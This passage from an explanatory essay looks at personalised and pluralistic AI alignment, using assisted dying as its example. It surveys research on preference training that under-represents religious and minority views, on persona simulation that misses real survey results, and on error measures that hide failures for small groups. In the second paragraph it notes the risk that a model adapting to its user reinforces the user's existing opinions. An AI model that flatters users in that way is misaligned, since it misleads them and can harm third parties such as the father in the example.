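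| Disagreement | Who is mainly affected? | Can the user's settings resolve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use religious language and arguments | The user | Yes |
| Whether to offer an opinion or only give the arguments | The user | Usually |
| Whether to ask if anyone is pressuring the father | The father | No |
| Whether an agent may submit the father's application | The father | No |
| Whether a hospital's system should suggest assisted dying to patients | The patients | No |

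Settings can also fail the person who chose them. Someone may turn off questions about their mental state while they are well, then need those questions during a crisis. Halpern and colleagues also mention the risk that a model which adapts to its user will reinforce the user's existing opinions. If the child hears only arguments they already accept, the father may suffer as a result.

People also disagree about which choices affect others. A supporter of assisted dying may think that a competent adult's request for help with his application for assisted dying is his own business. An opponent may think that society has a duty to protect his life even from his own decision. Personalisation lets opponents control what their own chatbots say, but it doesn't address their objection to chatbots helping strangers. Nor does it settle the moral question of whether they have a fair claim to influence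 those other conversations. Users of every version would still need common rules about harm to others, and some would be outvoted on those rules.

### Do models trained for pluralism represent minorities better?

Standard training can reflect some groups' views less well than others'. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises research from 2023 in which models trained on human feedback moved closer to the opinions of liberal, wealthier and more educated people, and reflected those of older and religious adults less well. This could matter when a model discusses assisted dying, which many religious people oppose. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) cites several studies in which such training concentrated a model's answers on a few options and favoured majority or culturally dominant views.

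Learning groups' preferences separately during training can reduce the imbalance. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, compared a standard scoring model with one that learned different sets of preferences separately. Overall accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups narrowed from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. This is clear evidence that averaging causes part of the problem, but the experiment was controlled and did not include the inconsistent answers that real people give. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) found that the resulting model also depends on who the raters are, what rating scale they use and how developers combine ratings that disagree.

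Asking a model to answer as a member of a group is much easier than collecting that group's opinions, but models do it poorly. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared surveys of real people with the answers of six models playing 640 invented characters. On average, the models missed the real percentages by 23 to 31 points per question. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, no model got the direction of the difference right more than 51 times. GPT-6-sol did no better than the much older GPT-4.1-mini. In a separate American test, 97% to 100% of its characters gave the same answer on three of five questions. A developer who relied on such characters to represent a minority could replace its members' opinions with a stereotype.

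Average results can hide this kind of error. In an example adapted from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of secular people and 20% of religious people support assisted dying, and the two groups are the same size. A model that reversed these figures would still match the overall average of 50% while getting both groups badly wrong. A standard measure of error can also miss a small minority. If 70% of people choose one answer, 20% a second and 10% a third, a model that gives those answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time has misplaced only a tenth of its answers, but it never gives the answer chosen by the smallest group.

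Most studies aren't detailed enough to detect such failures. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by October 2026 and found 29 that both stated a pluralistic goal and compared models with an identifiable human population. Only four of these tested whether answers covered a range of views, and none of the four did so separately for countries or demographic groups. More detailed tests would need much larger surveys. A random survey of 1,000 people would include only about 20 members of a 2% minority. An estimate of the minority's support for assisted dying based on those 20 people could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points, so researchers could not tell a model that represented the group well from one that was off by nearly 20 points.
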